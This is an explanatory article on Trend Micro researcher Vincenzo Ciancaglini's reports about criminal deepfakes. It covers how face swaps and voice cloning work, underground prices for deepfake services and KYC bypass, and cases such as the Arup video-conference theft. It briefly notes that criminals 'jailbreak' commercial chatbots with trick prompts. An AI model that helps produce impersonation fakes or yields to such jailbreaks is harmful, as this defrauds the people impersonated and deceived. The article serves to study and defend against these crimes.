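# Vincenzo Ciancaglini on deepfake-enabled crime, identity fraud and KYC bypass

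## Ciancaglini's reports and the kinds of deepfake they cover

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to pass as genuine. Some criminals use deepfakes to humiliate or blackmail the person shown. Others use them to pose as someone else, such as an executive ordering a payment, a relative in trouble or a new customer at a bank. A criminal posing as a bank customer has to get past KYC ("know your customer"), the identity checks that financial firms must run on customers to help prevent money laundering.

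Vincenzo Ciancaglini, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, has studied criminal uses of AI since 2020, nearly always with co-authors and most often with his colleague David Sancho. According to his speaker biography at HITB, a security conference, he earned his doctorate at INRIA, the French computer science institute, with a thesis on peer-to-peer networks. He joined Trend Micro's Forward-Looking Threat Research team in 2012, where his work includes analyzing underground forums. According to ONE Conference, another security event, the team looks three to four years ahead at technology and at how users and criminals will behave. Trend Micro now publishes its research under the name TrendAI.

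### The seven reports

- November 2020. Ciancaglini, Sancho and Craig Gibson wrote Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol's *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute, and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of Europol, the EU's police agency. It surveys present and possible future crimes involving AI and closes with a long case study of deepfakes.
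- August 2023. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, looked at what criminals were doing with ChatGPT and its imitators, and gave deepfakes a short section.
- May 2024. In TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, Ciancaglini and Sancho described the first proper criminal deepfake services, some of them aimed at KYC checks.
- July 2024. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Surging Hype*, covered a new batch of deepfake software on sale to criminals and the risk to people who are not celebrities.
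- July 2025. Sancho, Salvatore Gariuolo and Ciancaglini wrote TrendAI's *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It*, the only one of the seven that is about deepfakes from start to finish. It sorts the crimes by type of victim and reviews the tools.
- January 2026. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, reviewed the previous year: criminal chatbots, malware that queries AI models, and deepfakes.
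- November 2026. In *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime*, which TrendAI published on the 18th, Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini argue that AI has so far created no new kind of cybercrime, only made the old kinds cheaper and easier to run at scale.

Trend Micro sells protection against some of the threats these reports describe. The July 2025 report ends by promoting the deepfake detection in the company's business security product, and Sancho and Ciancaglini closed *Surging Hype* by recommending Deepfake Inspector, a Trend Micro tool that warns people of face swaps during live video calls. The trade site Techzine notes that this consumer tool is free, so any money from detection presumably comes from companies. In *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary that the London defence think tank RUSI published in August 2026, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl complain that security marketers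 in general keep announcing an AI revolution in cybercrime, based on a false premise about what drives criminals.

It is harder to say how much the commercial interest has influenced the reports. In the joint press release that UNICRI (2020) carried, Martin Roesler, the head of Ciancaglini's team, said that cybercriminals "have always been early adopters of the latest technology", but the report being announced had found surprisingly little criminal use of deepfakes. Three years later Sancho and Ciancaglini asked whether generative AI had disrupted the criminal underground as it had the software industry, and answered "No", which was unlikely to help sell detection software. By January 2026 the tone had changed, and Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote of an "inflection point" and a move to "industrialization". The commercial interest is a reason to discount such language, and the forecasts that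 come with it, more heavily than the observations of what was on sale and when.

### Evidence from the underground

For the 2020 report, the three organisations combined their own knowledge with what they gathered at a workshop that March. The participants came from an international police task force on cybercrime, the International Criminal Court and the advisory groups of Europol's cybercrime centre. Much of the deepfake case study retells incidents that others had already made public, such as the voice frauds that the security company Symantec had reported on.

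From 2023 on, the reports rely mainly on sales threads, tutorials and the arguments underneath them, found in forums, marketplaces and chat channels, many of them on the messaging app Telegram, where criminals trade tools and services. This is good evidence for some things. An advertisement shows that somebody was offering a service by a certain date and at a certain price, and it gives a fair idea of which crimes the seller thinks customers want to commit. In May 2024, for instance, TrendAI reported that deepfake makers usually charged from $10 for an image to $500 for a minute of video.

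An advertisement does not prove that the product works. Sellers of deepfakes show their best samples, usually of celebrities, and some guarantee success against particular cryptocurrency exchanges, which nobody outside the deal can check. Sometimes there may be no product. In the summer of 2023, a single Telegram channel advertised four criminal chatbots, at prices from $90 a month to $200 for life, and had removed all the offers by August. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no concrete proof that any of the four had worked. For deepfakes, they could draw on research by another security firm, Intel 471, which had surveyed several sellers in April 2023 and found no fully convincing sample at any price. Sancho and Ciancaglini often acknowledge this uncertainty, as when they add "if their advertisements are to be believed" to their description of the face-swapping software of July 2024.

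One seller was asking $300 a month for an unrestricted chatbot that supposedly ran on local machines. Ciancaglini and Sancho report that when the team examined it, they found strong evidence that it used one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google and routed requests to hide where they went. The 2024 and 2025 reports describe no comparable test of a deepfake service sold to criminals, so claims about the quality of those services rest mostly on samples and sales talk.

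Advertisements for criminal deepfake tools don't show how often anyone uses them. In July 2025 TrendAI noted that some of the tools from its 2024 survey had fallen out of use, and suggested that ordinary commercial and open-source software had made them obsolete. If that is right, the specialist market, and the number of advertisements with it, could shrink while the number of criminals making deepfakes grows. The same report includes one figure from the company's internal data, on scams that use video, but doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentages.

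Other researchers who read this kind of material tend to draw more limited conclusions from it. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period to learn how cybercriminals understand AI and talk about exploiting it, a question that such conversations can answer. *AI in the underground*, from the rival security company Sophos, similarly notes that many of the claims lack validation but that the posts do reveal perceptions. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh concludes that cybercriminals are experimenting with AI tools but, as far as his team can tell, are not getting real benefit from them. GAIL (2026), the university's generative AI laboratory, published his findings in May. They are hard to reconcile with the claim of "industrialization" made four months earlier, but Collier is speaking of AI tools in general, and deepfakes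 could well be an exception.

### Five kinds of fake

The 2020 case study has the fullest account of the technology. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol divide fakes into five categories:

- Face replacement, or face swapping, stitches one person's face onto another person. The videos that made deepfakes famous were of this kind: at the end of 2017 an anonymous user of the website Reddit posted pornographic films with the faces of Scarlett Johansson, Taylor Swift and other stars.
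- Face re-enactment keeps the face but manipulates its features, so that the person seems to say something they never said.
- Face generation creates a convincing portrait of a person who does not exist. In 2019 a "Katie Jones", supposedly employed at a Washington think tank, had built up connections with US officials on LinkedIn before experts concluded that her profile was fictitious and her photo the work of AI.
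- Speech synthesis produces an artificial voice or recording. Voice cloning is the variety that matters most for fraud: new speech in a particular person's voice, generated from a sample of it.
- Shallowfakes are misleading recordings that somebody has made with ordinary editing, by slowing a clip down, say, or splicing a speech.

A shallowfake involves no AI, so it is not a deepfake by the usual definition. Ciancaglini and his co-authors still treat it as part of the same phenomenon, and one of their cases shows why. Criminals took audio of a former executive director of Europol from a public interview, edited it, and used it to try to extort 10,000 euros. The scheme failed when the victim called Europol to ask about getting the money back.

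The five categories don't fully cover even the case study's own material. The authors also describe face morphing, which fits none of the categories neatly. In face morphing, a forger blends photos of two or more people into one picture that resembles them all, so that they can share a passport.

### How face swaps and voice cloning work

The face swap in the 2020 report uses an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks in sequence. The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Turning face A into face B requires one encoder, *E*, and two decoders, *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub>.

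1. In training, pictures of both people go through the same encoder. Decoder *D*<sub>A</sub> learns to rebuild the pictures of A, and *D*<sub>B</sub> those of B. Training continues until *D*<sub>A</sub>(*E*(*a*)) closely resembles the original picture *a*, and *D*<sub>B</sub>(*E*(*b*)) the original *b*.
2. Because one encoder has to serve both faces, its numbers come to represent what the two have in common, such as the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Whatever is peculiar to A or to B ends up in that person's decoder.
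3. For the swap, a picture of A goes through the encoder as before, but the numbers then go to the other decoder: *D*<sub>B</sub>(*E*(*a*)). Out comes B's face with A's expression, turned the way A's head was turned.
4. A video needs the same operation on every frame.

The method needs a lot of source material. Decoder *D*<sub>B</sub> can only draw convincingly what it has learned about B, so it needs images of B from many angles and with many expressions. Each new victim requires training again.

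The second technique in the case study, the generative adversarial network (GAN), dates from 2014. It trains two networks against each other. A generator produces, for example, pictures of faces, and a discriminator receives these mixed with real photographs and classifies each as real or generated. Each result is used to adjust both networks, so that the generator's pictures pass as real more often and the discriminator gets better at detecting them. After enough rounds, the generator can produce a new portrait that resembles the training photos without copying any one of them. In 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini still called GANs the typical way to make deepfakes, but wrote that a video indistinguishable from reality could take many hours of professional finishing afterwards.

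Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears, have replaced GANs in most image and video generation. Newer face-swap systems don't need to be trained for each pair of faces. Their developers train one network in advance on a very large number of people, and it then extracts the identifying features of a new face from a photograph.

The amount of source material needed for a deepfake has fallen greatly, though the figures come mostly from Trend Micro, which draws on sellers' claims. In 2020 Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought it notable that some online services needed as few as 250 photos. By July 2024 sellers were promising a face swap from one or a few pictures, in advertisements that Sancho and Ciancaglini collected. The sellers' promises are unverified but not implausible, because the three organisations already knew in 2020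 of a laboratory model at Samsung that could make a realistic "talking head" from a handful of images.

Voice cloning also came to need less source material, and the change was faster. The 2020 report describes systems that learn a target's speech patterns from conference calls, YouTube videos or recorded talks and then generate new sentences. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini still wrote that a criminal needed "enough voice samples". Nine months later, in *Back to the Hype*, they wrote that a few seconds of audio were enough, and many people have already posted that much on social media. Commercial services sell voice cloning in two main forms. Text-to-speech reads a typed script aloud in the cloned voice, with control over intonation and emotion. A voice changer makes one person's speech sound like another's, and if it works in real time, it can be used in a phone conversation.

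The latest video generators can work from a written description of the scene, without any footage. In January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho were unsure whether criminals would start using them soon, because of the computing power they require and the restrictions and watermarks that the large providers impose. A fraudster who wants to impersonate a particular private person would still need images of that person's face or recordings of their voice.

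## Why criminals were slow to adopt deepfakes, and what changed

By 2020 face-swapping software had been publicly available for about three years, but criminals had rarely used it to make money. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found "surprisingly few" malicious cases outside pornography. Researchers had counted roughly 15,000 deepfake videos in 2019, and 96% of them were pornographic.

The three organisations gave three reasons: a deepfake has a short life-span, making one took skill, and criminals had traditional attacks that worked better. The short life-span matters mostly for fakes that the public sees. A bogus video of a politician loses its value once the politician denies it, but a thief may only need to fool one employee during one phone call. The need for skill was likely to be temporary, and the same report predicted that AI sold as a service would reduce it. Ciancaglini and his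 colleagues later built a general argument on the remaining reason, competition from older methods.

### The easy-life argument

In May 2024 TrendAI set out three rules of the cybercriminal business: criminals want an easy life, a new tool must bring a higher return than the old one, and criminals prefer evolution to revolution. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Criminals who work for money try to earn it with as little effort as possible and as little risk of prison.
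2. A new technology brings unknowns, and every unknown is a risk.
3. It is therefore not enough for the technology to be good. It has to earn more, for the effort and risk, than the methods that already work.
4. Even then, criminals add it to an existing scheme a piece at a time, because a complete overhaul would bring too many unknowns at once.
5. Until about 2023 deepfakes didn't earn more. They cost too much skill or money, and ordinary scams were doing fine.

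If all this is right, adoption should start slowly and pick up as deepfakes become cheap and easy to make.

Sancho and Ciancaglini's best examples come from chatbots. In April 2023 the maker of a spam-sending program announced a ChatGPT feature to help customers write their emails, which improved one step of the spam business and left the rest unchanged. Four months later, the seller of the only criminal chatbot that Sancho and Ciancaglini thought had a custom model shut it down, complaining of too much media exposure. By May 2024 nobody had seriously tried to replace it. Training a model was expensive, and criminals could still cheaply "jailbreak" an existing one by writing prompts that trick a commercial chatbot into breaking its own rules.

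Ciancaglini made the same case in *Five ways criminals are using AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). He said most criminals are regular people who need to be productive and are "not living in some dark lair and plotting things." He explained that a new technology has to bring higher rewards than the current one to be worth its unknown risks, such as a greater chance of getting caught.

The whole team shares this idea. Hilt and McArdle, two of Ciancaglini's colleagues, write that Trend Micro internally speaks of "Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption", and they expect the laws to apply to how criminals adopt AI agents too. Robert McArdle, who directs the company's cybercrime research and managed the 2020 report, said more bluntly in a podcast interview that an easy life is "the entire point of being a criminal in the first place". Team Cymru, another security company, wrote up the interview in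 *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes*.

This explanation is convincing for fraudsters, but it covers only people who want money. People who make pornographic fakes of an actress or an ex-partner usually aren't comparing returns, which may be why pornography was so far ahead in 2019. The argument is also hard to refute, because one can always say that the return was too low when criminals ignored a technology and had risen when they adopted it. A better test would compare what an hour of work earns in deepfake fraud with what it earns in, say, an ordinary email scam. The 2023 and 2024 reports contain no such comparison.

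Lyne and MacColl argue in a RUSI commentary that cybercriminals typically innovate because somebody has closed off a source of income, and much less because a new technology has opened an opportunity. This is compatible with the three rules, since a new method can more easily beat one that no longer pays. But the two explanations imply different timing. Deepfakes should spread when they become cheaper, by Trend Micro's reasoning, or when something else stops working, by Lyne and MacColl's.

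### From poor samples to a price list

In August 2023, deepfakes were already on sale in the criminal underground, but they weren't very good. The sellers Intel 471 had surveyed that spring typically asked for around $500, and the most expensive asked for several times as much. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought the quality was poor because making a very realistic video completely convincing took a lot of expensive labour, and criminals had no repeatable line of business that would pay for it. They also found no meaningful discussion on criminal forums of the popular AI image generators.

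Nine months later TrendAI reported "actual criminal deepfake services". The sellers had portfolios and price lists, and a minute of video could cost $500 or more. "We've seen deepfakes finally being marketed in the underground," Ciancaglini told MIT Technology Review.

TrendAI wrote that deepfake videos still could not fool people who knew the impersonated person well. The change seems to have been that criminals had found buyers for fakes of middling quality. An advertisement in which a fake Elon Musk recommends an investment only has to work on a few of the many strangers who see it. Other sellers offered pictures for getting past the identity checks of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, where nobody knows the customer's face. Criminals had thus found the business model they lacked in 2023, without the high quality that Sancho and Ciancaglini had thought it would have to pay for.

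By the end of July 2024, criminals could also buy software to make the fakes themselves. Sancho and Ciancaglini described one program that turned a photograph into a talking 3D avatar, another that replaced faces in recorded videos, and two more for live video calls. They took this as a sign that deepfakes were passing from state-sponsored propagandists to ordinary criminals, who would use them for scams and extortion.

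### Ordinary software takes over

In July 2025, TrendAI suggested that ordinary software had made some specialist criminal tools obsolete, so the market for them may have been short-lived. The prices make this plausible. A minute of criminal deepfake video could cost $500 in 2024, while one ordinary website swapped faces for $10 a video. Several open-source programs did it for free, though they required some expertise and a powerful computer, and cloud services had removed the need for the computer. Decent voice cloning started at about $5 a month, though the best services cost more than $1,000. TrendAI didn't compare the quality of these products with that of the criminal tools.

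Forum posts also suggest that criminals use open-source deepfake tools. In November 2024 a member of one criminal forum shared a detailed tutorial for a free, open-source deepfake program. In January 2025 someone who made deepfake images to order listed the tools they used, and the face-swapping programs were all open-source. Anyone can get those programs, so customers are presumably paying for the seller's time and skill. That would explain how specialist software could decline while deepfake-as-a-service, the sale of made-to-order fakes to other criminals, continued.

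Still, a criminal tool may disappear for other reasons. Its seller may have been a swindler, as several of the chatbot sellers of 2023 probably were, or may have stopped for fear of the police. The authors wrote only that cheap ordinary software "could" be the explanation. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026), an article in the online newspaper Digital Journal, supports the broader picture. It describes new threat intelligence indicating that criminals are now less concerned with developing sophisticated AI than with sharing the tools, prompts and access they need to industrialise existing fraud.

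In January 2026 Ciancaglini and Sancho went further, announcing the move to "industrialization" and writing that synthetic media had gone from novelty to commodity. The 2025 price lists support the word "commodity" fairly well, since anyone can buy the product from many competing suppliers for very little money. Industrialization is a claim about the amount of crime, and the deepfake part of the January report doesn't support it with any count of fakes, sellers or victims.

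### How the forecasts turned out

In August 2023 Sancho and Ciancaglini expected audio deepfakes to take off "a lot sooner" than video. They were right about the technology. By May 2024 TrendAI had found that criminals preferred audio for targeting individuals, because a cloned voice cost less, needed less source material and was more convincing than a video.

It is less clear whether criminals used audio more than video. The deepfake services that TrendAI found on sale in 2024 made images and videos, and that year's most famous deepfake theft, of $25 million from a company in Hong Kong, involved a faked video conference. Perhaps the services didn't offer voice cloning because lawful companies already sold it too cheaply for criminals to compete. The reports don't include figures for voice and video fraud that would answer the question.

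In a second forecast, in May 2024, TrendAI wrote that "truly disruptive attacks" with generative AI would probably not be widespread for another 12 to 24 months, which meant some time between May 2025 and May 2026. The forecast is hard to assess because TrendAI never said what would count as disruptive. TrendAI also seems to have changed its view quickly. In May 2024 it wrote that criminals were "still lagging behind", but twelve weeks later it wrote that the abuse of generative AI was developing "at a blazing pace". In January 2026, within the forecast period, Ciancaglini and Sancho saw harm "at an industrial scale", so by their own account the prediction came true roughly on time.

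University researchers saw much less disruption. Ben Collier's team at Edinburgh, which found no real benefit to criminals from AI, had its study accepted for a peer-reviewed workshop in June 2026. The team's message to industry, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* (2026), was "don't panic yet". The team was more worried about companies and the public adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. In their study of forum conversations, Dupont and colleagues report growing curiosity about AI, which one would expect early in a technology's adoption and which is some way short of industrialization. One of the three researchers works for Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company, so the disagreement isn't simply between sceptical academics and an alarmed industry.

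Criminal use of deepfakes could still boom without showing up in forum conversations, because a gang that is succeeding with cloned voices has little reason to discuss it there.

In November 2025, Trend Micro (2025) predicted in its publicity that 2026 would be the year cybercrime became fully industrialized, with ransomware that could manage itself, from picking victims to negotiating the ransom. Two months later, its researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho were more cautious. They called the outlook for 2026 "not apocalyptic" and "incremental", and expected deepfakes to keep getting better and cheaper. Their forecast has proved more accurate, at least judging by what they and their colleague Gariuolo published in November 2026.

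### Old crimes or new ones?

In July 2024 Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that deepfakes "do not just improve old tricks but enable new original scams". In November 2026 Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini wrote that AI "has yet to create new cybercrime". They proposed seven principles to explain where AI is already industrialising existing cybercrime and where it "remains bounded".

The later view fits the 2024 examples better than the earlier one. Sancho and Ciancaglini had imagined criminals faking video calls, opening accounts with stolen identity documents, making investment videos that address each victim by name, and putting a person's face into a compromising film. These are forms of impersonation, identity fraud, phishing and blackmail, which people committed long before deepfakes. In January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho described the fake kidnapping call, in which a cloned voice begs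 for ransom, as an enhanced version of the old "stranded traveler" scam.

Blackmail with fake nude pictures is the hardest case for the later view. Extortion is old, but blackmailers used to need a real compromising picture, and most people had never given anyone the chance to take one. Now blackmailers can make a fake from an ordinary social media photo. Ciancaglini and Sancho called these schemes "novel" and pointed out that they expose groups blackmailers had previously targeted less, especially teenagers.

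Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as a kind of crime. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, an article for UNICRI, starts from the criminologist David Wall's division into crimes against the machine, such as hacking, crimes using the machine, such as online fraud, and crimes in the machine, which concern illegal content. Deepfake fraud and fake nudes fit into these existing categories. The article's only category that isn't Wall's is crimes *by* the machine, which an AI commits itself, and a fraudster's use of a deepfake isn't one. Janus (2026), in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, also for UNICRI, takes the opposite side, arguing that AI has changed both the "nature and magnitude" of cybercrime over the last two years. Janus and the Trend Micro researchers largely agree on magnitude. The November 2026 position on the nature of cybercrime seems stronger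 if a crime is defined by what the criminal is trying to get, and Janus's seems stronger if it is defined by who can become a victim and how.

### Are deepfakes the most mature criminal use of AI?

In 2020, Ciancaglini and his co-authors called deepfakes "one of the most visible" malicious uses of AI. They did not claim that deepfakes were the most mature criminal use, though the attention deepfakes attract can give that impression. Criminals make deepfakes for people to see or hear, and journalists like to write about them, whereas a phishing email polished by a chatbot looks like any other email.

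In its July 2025 report, TrendAI used the phrase "extremely mature" to describe the market for AI-generated voices. Most of that market consists of lawful companies whose customers want audiobooks, voiceovers or automated customer service. Criminals benefit from its maturity because they can use the same products, but that doesn't mean many of them do. In January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that the market for criminal chatbots had also "notably matured", with a few established sellers replacing many short-lived ones.

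Criminals probably use generative AI more for text than for deepfakes. Mislav Balunović, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that phishing was their biggest use of it. TrendAI's May 2024 report supports this, describing machine translation as one of the most disruptive features for criminals because it opened up countries whose languages they didn't speak. This evidence is more than two years old, and deepfakes have become much cheaper since. Even so, it would be fairer to summarize Ciancaglini's work as saying that voice cloning is the most mature kind of deepfake than to call it "most mature" without qualification.

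### What providers can do

If criminals use the same products as everyone else, the companies that sell those products are in a position to stop some of them. A criminal toolmaker won't cooperate, but a company with a brand, a bank account and paying customers might. In July 2025 TrendAI proposed several safeguards for such companies:

- checking the identity of users;
- asking users to justify generating content with another person's likeness;
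- filtering prompts in real time, and blocking output that breaks the company's own policies;
- adding fingerprinting information to the media, so that others can recognise it as AI-generated;
- keeping comprehensive logs on the company's servers, as evidence in case of abuse.

Some providers had already taken steps of this kind. One voice company put a watermark in its audio and attached metadata that helps to trace a clip's origin. The website that charged $10 for a face swap marked its videos and had a policy of making them "imperfect by design". But TrendAI found that services that add watermarks often remove them automatically in paid plans. One face-swapping app did so from $9.99 a month. A fraudster can therefore get a clean copy for about ten dollars, and the watermark only identifies fakes made with the free version. Services have a commercial reason to remove it, because film-makers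 and advertisers don't want a logo across the picture either. A watermark that viewers can't see but software can detect would suit these customers and still help to identify fakes, as long as somebody at the receiving end checks for it.

The other proposals also have weaknesses. A criminal who can get past a bank's identity check with a fake face can probably get past a software company's. Logs help the police only after the fraud, and only if the account leads to a real person. Filtering is difficult when the request looks innocent, such as a request for a male voice saying "please transfer the money today."

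Open-source software is the most serious objection, because once people run a program on their own computers, no company sees the prompts, keeps the logs or can close the account, and a skilled user can remove any watermarking code. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that when malware queries a commercial AI model, the provider can revoke the access key once it discovers the attack, which works as a "kill switch". A provider has less power over deepfakes, even those made with its own service, because the criminal keeps every finished file, and it has none when the criminal uses an open-source program. Such programs do demand more skill and better hardware, which TrendAI said in 2025 limits their misuse to more advanced criminals, but the same report describes forum tutorials that teach the skill.

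Safeguards at commercial providers would therefore mostly make deepfakes harder for the least capable criminals to produce. By Trend Micro's three rules, this is worth doing, because criminals who want an easy life may well go back to an older scam if the convenient tool starts to require a passport. But the safeguards work only if most providers take part, and TrendAI warned that a single company's failure to respond could have severe and irreversible consequences.

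By January 2026 Ciancaglini and Sancho were writing that offensive use was "a primary, not incidental, use case" for AI products, and that companies should design their products, and governments regulate them, accordingly. They gave no figures for the share of use that is criminal, and crime seems unlikely to be a primary use of voice cloning or video generation as a whole. The case for safeguards doesn't depend on that claim, because a small fraction of a very large number of users can do a great deal of harm, and selling watermark removal for ten dollars makes that easier.

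## Cloned voices and faces used to deceive people

TrendAI reported in May 2024 that criminals preferred cloned voices for deceiving someone's family, arguing that fake videos could fool strangers but not people close to the person shown. If this is right, knowing somebody well should protect a victim against fake video, but much less against a fake voice. The evidence mostly supports TrendAI's claim about voices. There is less evidence on video, and the best-known theft suggests that criminals can get around the problem without making better videos.

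### The phone call of 2019

In CEO fraud, a criminal poses as an executive to make an employee send money or data. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a Hungarian bank account because he believed his boss at the German parent company had ordered it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol wrote in 2020 that the criminal had phoned him, but TrendAI wrote in July 2025 that the fake was a WhatsApp audio message.

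Accounts that describe the 2019 CEO voice fraud as a phone call are correct. The original report, The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), describes three calls, and Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company* also describes a call. The difference between a call and a voice message matters because a criminal can prepare a message in advance and never has to answer a question, while holding a conversation in a cloned voice would have been much harder in 2019.

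The evidence that the criminals used AI is weaker than either Trend Micro report implies. It comes from the victim's insurer, Euler Hermes. Nobody recorded the call, the insurer didn't know what software the thieves had used, and the police inquiry ended without a suspect. Rüdiger Kirsch, the insurer's fraud expert, believed they had used commercial voice software. He had copied his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real, which shows only that the thieves could have done the same. A human mimic could also explain the call. The 2020 report says in a passage about bank call centres that the fraudsters who ring them often have "very advanced voice-acting skills".

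It is clearer that the victim knew the voice. He and his boss had spoken directly several times, according to the Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a reprint of a Washington Post article. He found the request "rather strange" but the voice so lifelike that he felt he had to obey. If it was a clone, the case supports TrendAI's argument about audio. The thieves also pressured him by calling late on a Friday and demanding payment within the hour. A Symantec researcher told the Post that some faked voices wouldn't fool a calm listener, and that thieves explain away the glitches by pretending to be in a lift or a car.

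When the caller asked for a second payment, the director became suspicious. The promised reimbursement hadn't arrived, and the call came from an Austrian number. He rang his boss, and while they were talking the impostor called again.

### The video conference in Hong Kong

In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email about confidential transactions, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee then joined a group video conference in which, according to the police, everyone else was fake, and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first and discovered the fraud only by checking with the head office. The case became public in February, and in May the engineering company Arup confirmed that it was the victim.

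The evidence that AI was used is firmer here than in the British case. In an early report, The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024), a police officer was still "speculating" about it. Arup later confirmed to Fortune that the criminals had used "fake voices and images". In June the Hong Kong government wrote in *LCQ9*, a reply to a legislator, that the police believed the criminals had made the conference from public videos of the finance chief.

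According to police, the criminals had recorded the video in advance, and it involved no dialogue with the victim, as HKFP (2024) also reported. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The criminals sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. TrendAI's 2025 description of the event as a "real-time video conversation" differs from the police account.

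This makes the case a poor test of whether video can fool people who know the impersonated person well. The published accounts don't establish how well the employee knew the finance chief, who worked on another continent, and a subordinate who only has to listen has little chance to notice anything wrong. The staging seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the pictures. The method worked again that May, when a fake finance chief got nearly HK$4 million from another company after a video conference of almost 30 minutes. The police believe this video was also altered public footage.

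Recorded voice messages offer criminals the same advantage with less work. In early 2025 a Hong Kong merchant lost HK$145 million while negotiating to buy equipment for cryptocurrency mining. Lo's *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* reported that the criminals had imitated the voice of a mainland company's financial manager, and according to the Bangkok Post they did so in WhatsApp voice messages. The Standard reported that it was the city's largest single fraud of the first nine months of that year. The Standard also reported a more recent case, in which a businessman lost over HK$10 million to a deepfake voice message imitating his father. This is probably the best single example for TrendAI's argument, because few voices are more familiar than a father's, but the newspaper gives few details.

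### How well listeners recognise a clone

Experiments suggest that people are bad at detecting cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Barrington and colleagues using clones from a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker around 80% of the time. They correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the voices were real. The 80% figure matters more for fraud, since the victim of a scam call is usually wondering who is speaking rather than whether the speaker is a machine.

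*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) asked 22 people to classify 16 clips from recorded scam calls as human or AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With so few people and clips, the exact number doesn't mean much, but a separate measure of their ability to tell the two apart was also about zero. Awareness training didn't seem to help, as those who had taken part in cybersecurity programmes got an average of 9.6 clips wrong.

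A 2022 study by Müller and colleagues, included in the survey, found that native speakers were better than others at detecting audio deepfakes, older people were worse, and IT experience made no difference.

None of these results shows how well a mother would recognise a clone of her own child's voice. *VIPBench* (2026), a collection of 124,876 judgments by 1,290 listeners, comes a little closer, because it separates the trials in which a listener chose the speaker's correct name from the rest. But a listener can name a speaker without knowing the voice as well as a parent knows their child's. Participants are also calm and listening for fakes, unlike a parent who hears a child crying for help. All the experiments used only audio, so TrendAI's claim about video still rests mainly on the researchers' judgment of the fakes they had seen in 2024.

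### Broad and targeted scams

In July 2025 TrendAI divided deepfake crimes by victim and by how much the criminals tailor them. It classed CEO fraud and fake job candidates as targeted crimes against firms, and bypassing identity checks as a broad one. It classed virtual kidnapping and the stranded-traveller scam as targeted crimes against individuals, and fake advertisements, romance scams and sexual blackmail as broad ones, though criminals can tailor the last two.

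In a **virtual kidnapping**, the criminal calls a family and claims to be holding a son or daughter, who is safe and knows nothing about it. The criminal uses a clone of that person's voice as proof. To do this, the criminal has to find out who is related to whom and get a recording of the voice, usually from social media.

In the **stranded-traveller scam**, a criminal uses a stolen email account to write to everyone in its address book, pretending to be the owner and claiming to have had an accident abroad and to need money urgently. A cloned voice makes the story more credible. TrendAI calls the scam "targeted", which is only partly accurate because the criminal picks one person to impersonate but tries all of that person's contacts.

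**Romance scams** need the most patience, since the criminal spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust before bringing up an investment. A new partner's refusal to appear on camera used to be a good reason for suspicion, and a live face swap removes it. The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) describes a gang that took HK$360 million, about $46 million, from men in several countries by appearing as attractive women in video calls. The police arrested 27 people. The South China Morning Post reported that the gang worked from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit and had recruited digital media graduates. The victims had never met the women they thought they were seeing, so familiarity couldn't protect them, and by TrendAI's argument this is where video will work.

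A **fake job candidate** applies for remote work with a real person's identity and CV, uses a deepfake of that person's face in the video interview and gets the technical answers from a chatbot. Once hired, the criminal draws a salary for a few months before stealing data or installing ransomware. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe North Korean operatives who have kept such jobs for months or even years and whose salaries go to the regime. Besides deepfakes, that operation depends on stolen credentials, invented work histories and software that hides the worker's location.

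Fake advertisements require the least knowledge of the victim, and many may fail. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the Hong Kong police learned of 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities online, but received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

### How common these frauds are

According to internal data in TrendAI's July 2025 report, the share of "attempted scam video scenarios" that used deepfakes rose from 4% in February 2025 to 24% in March.

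This is weak evidence of a trend. TrendAI published neither the number of cases nor a definition of a scenario. If there were 25 cases a month, the rise would be from one deepfake to six, which could be chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if there were thousands, but a single busy gang or a change in which customers used the company's detector could still account for the rise. TrendAI published the report in July but gave no figures for the months after March, so the report doesn't show whether the rise lasted.

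Official loss figures are more useful, though they also have problems. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, was the first annual report to count complaints involving AI separately.

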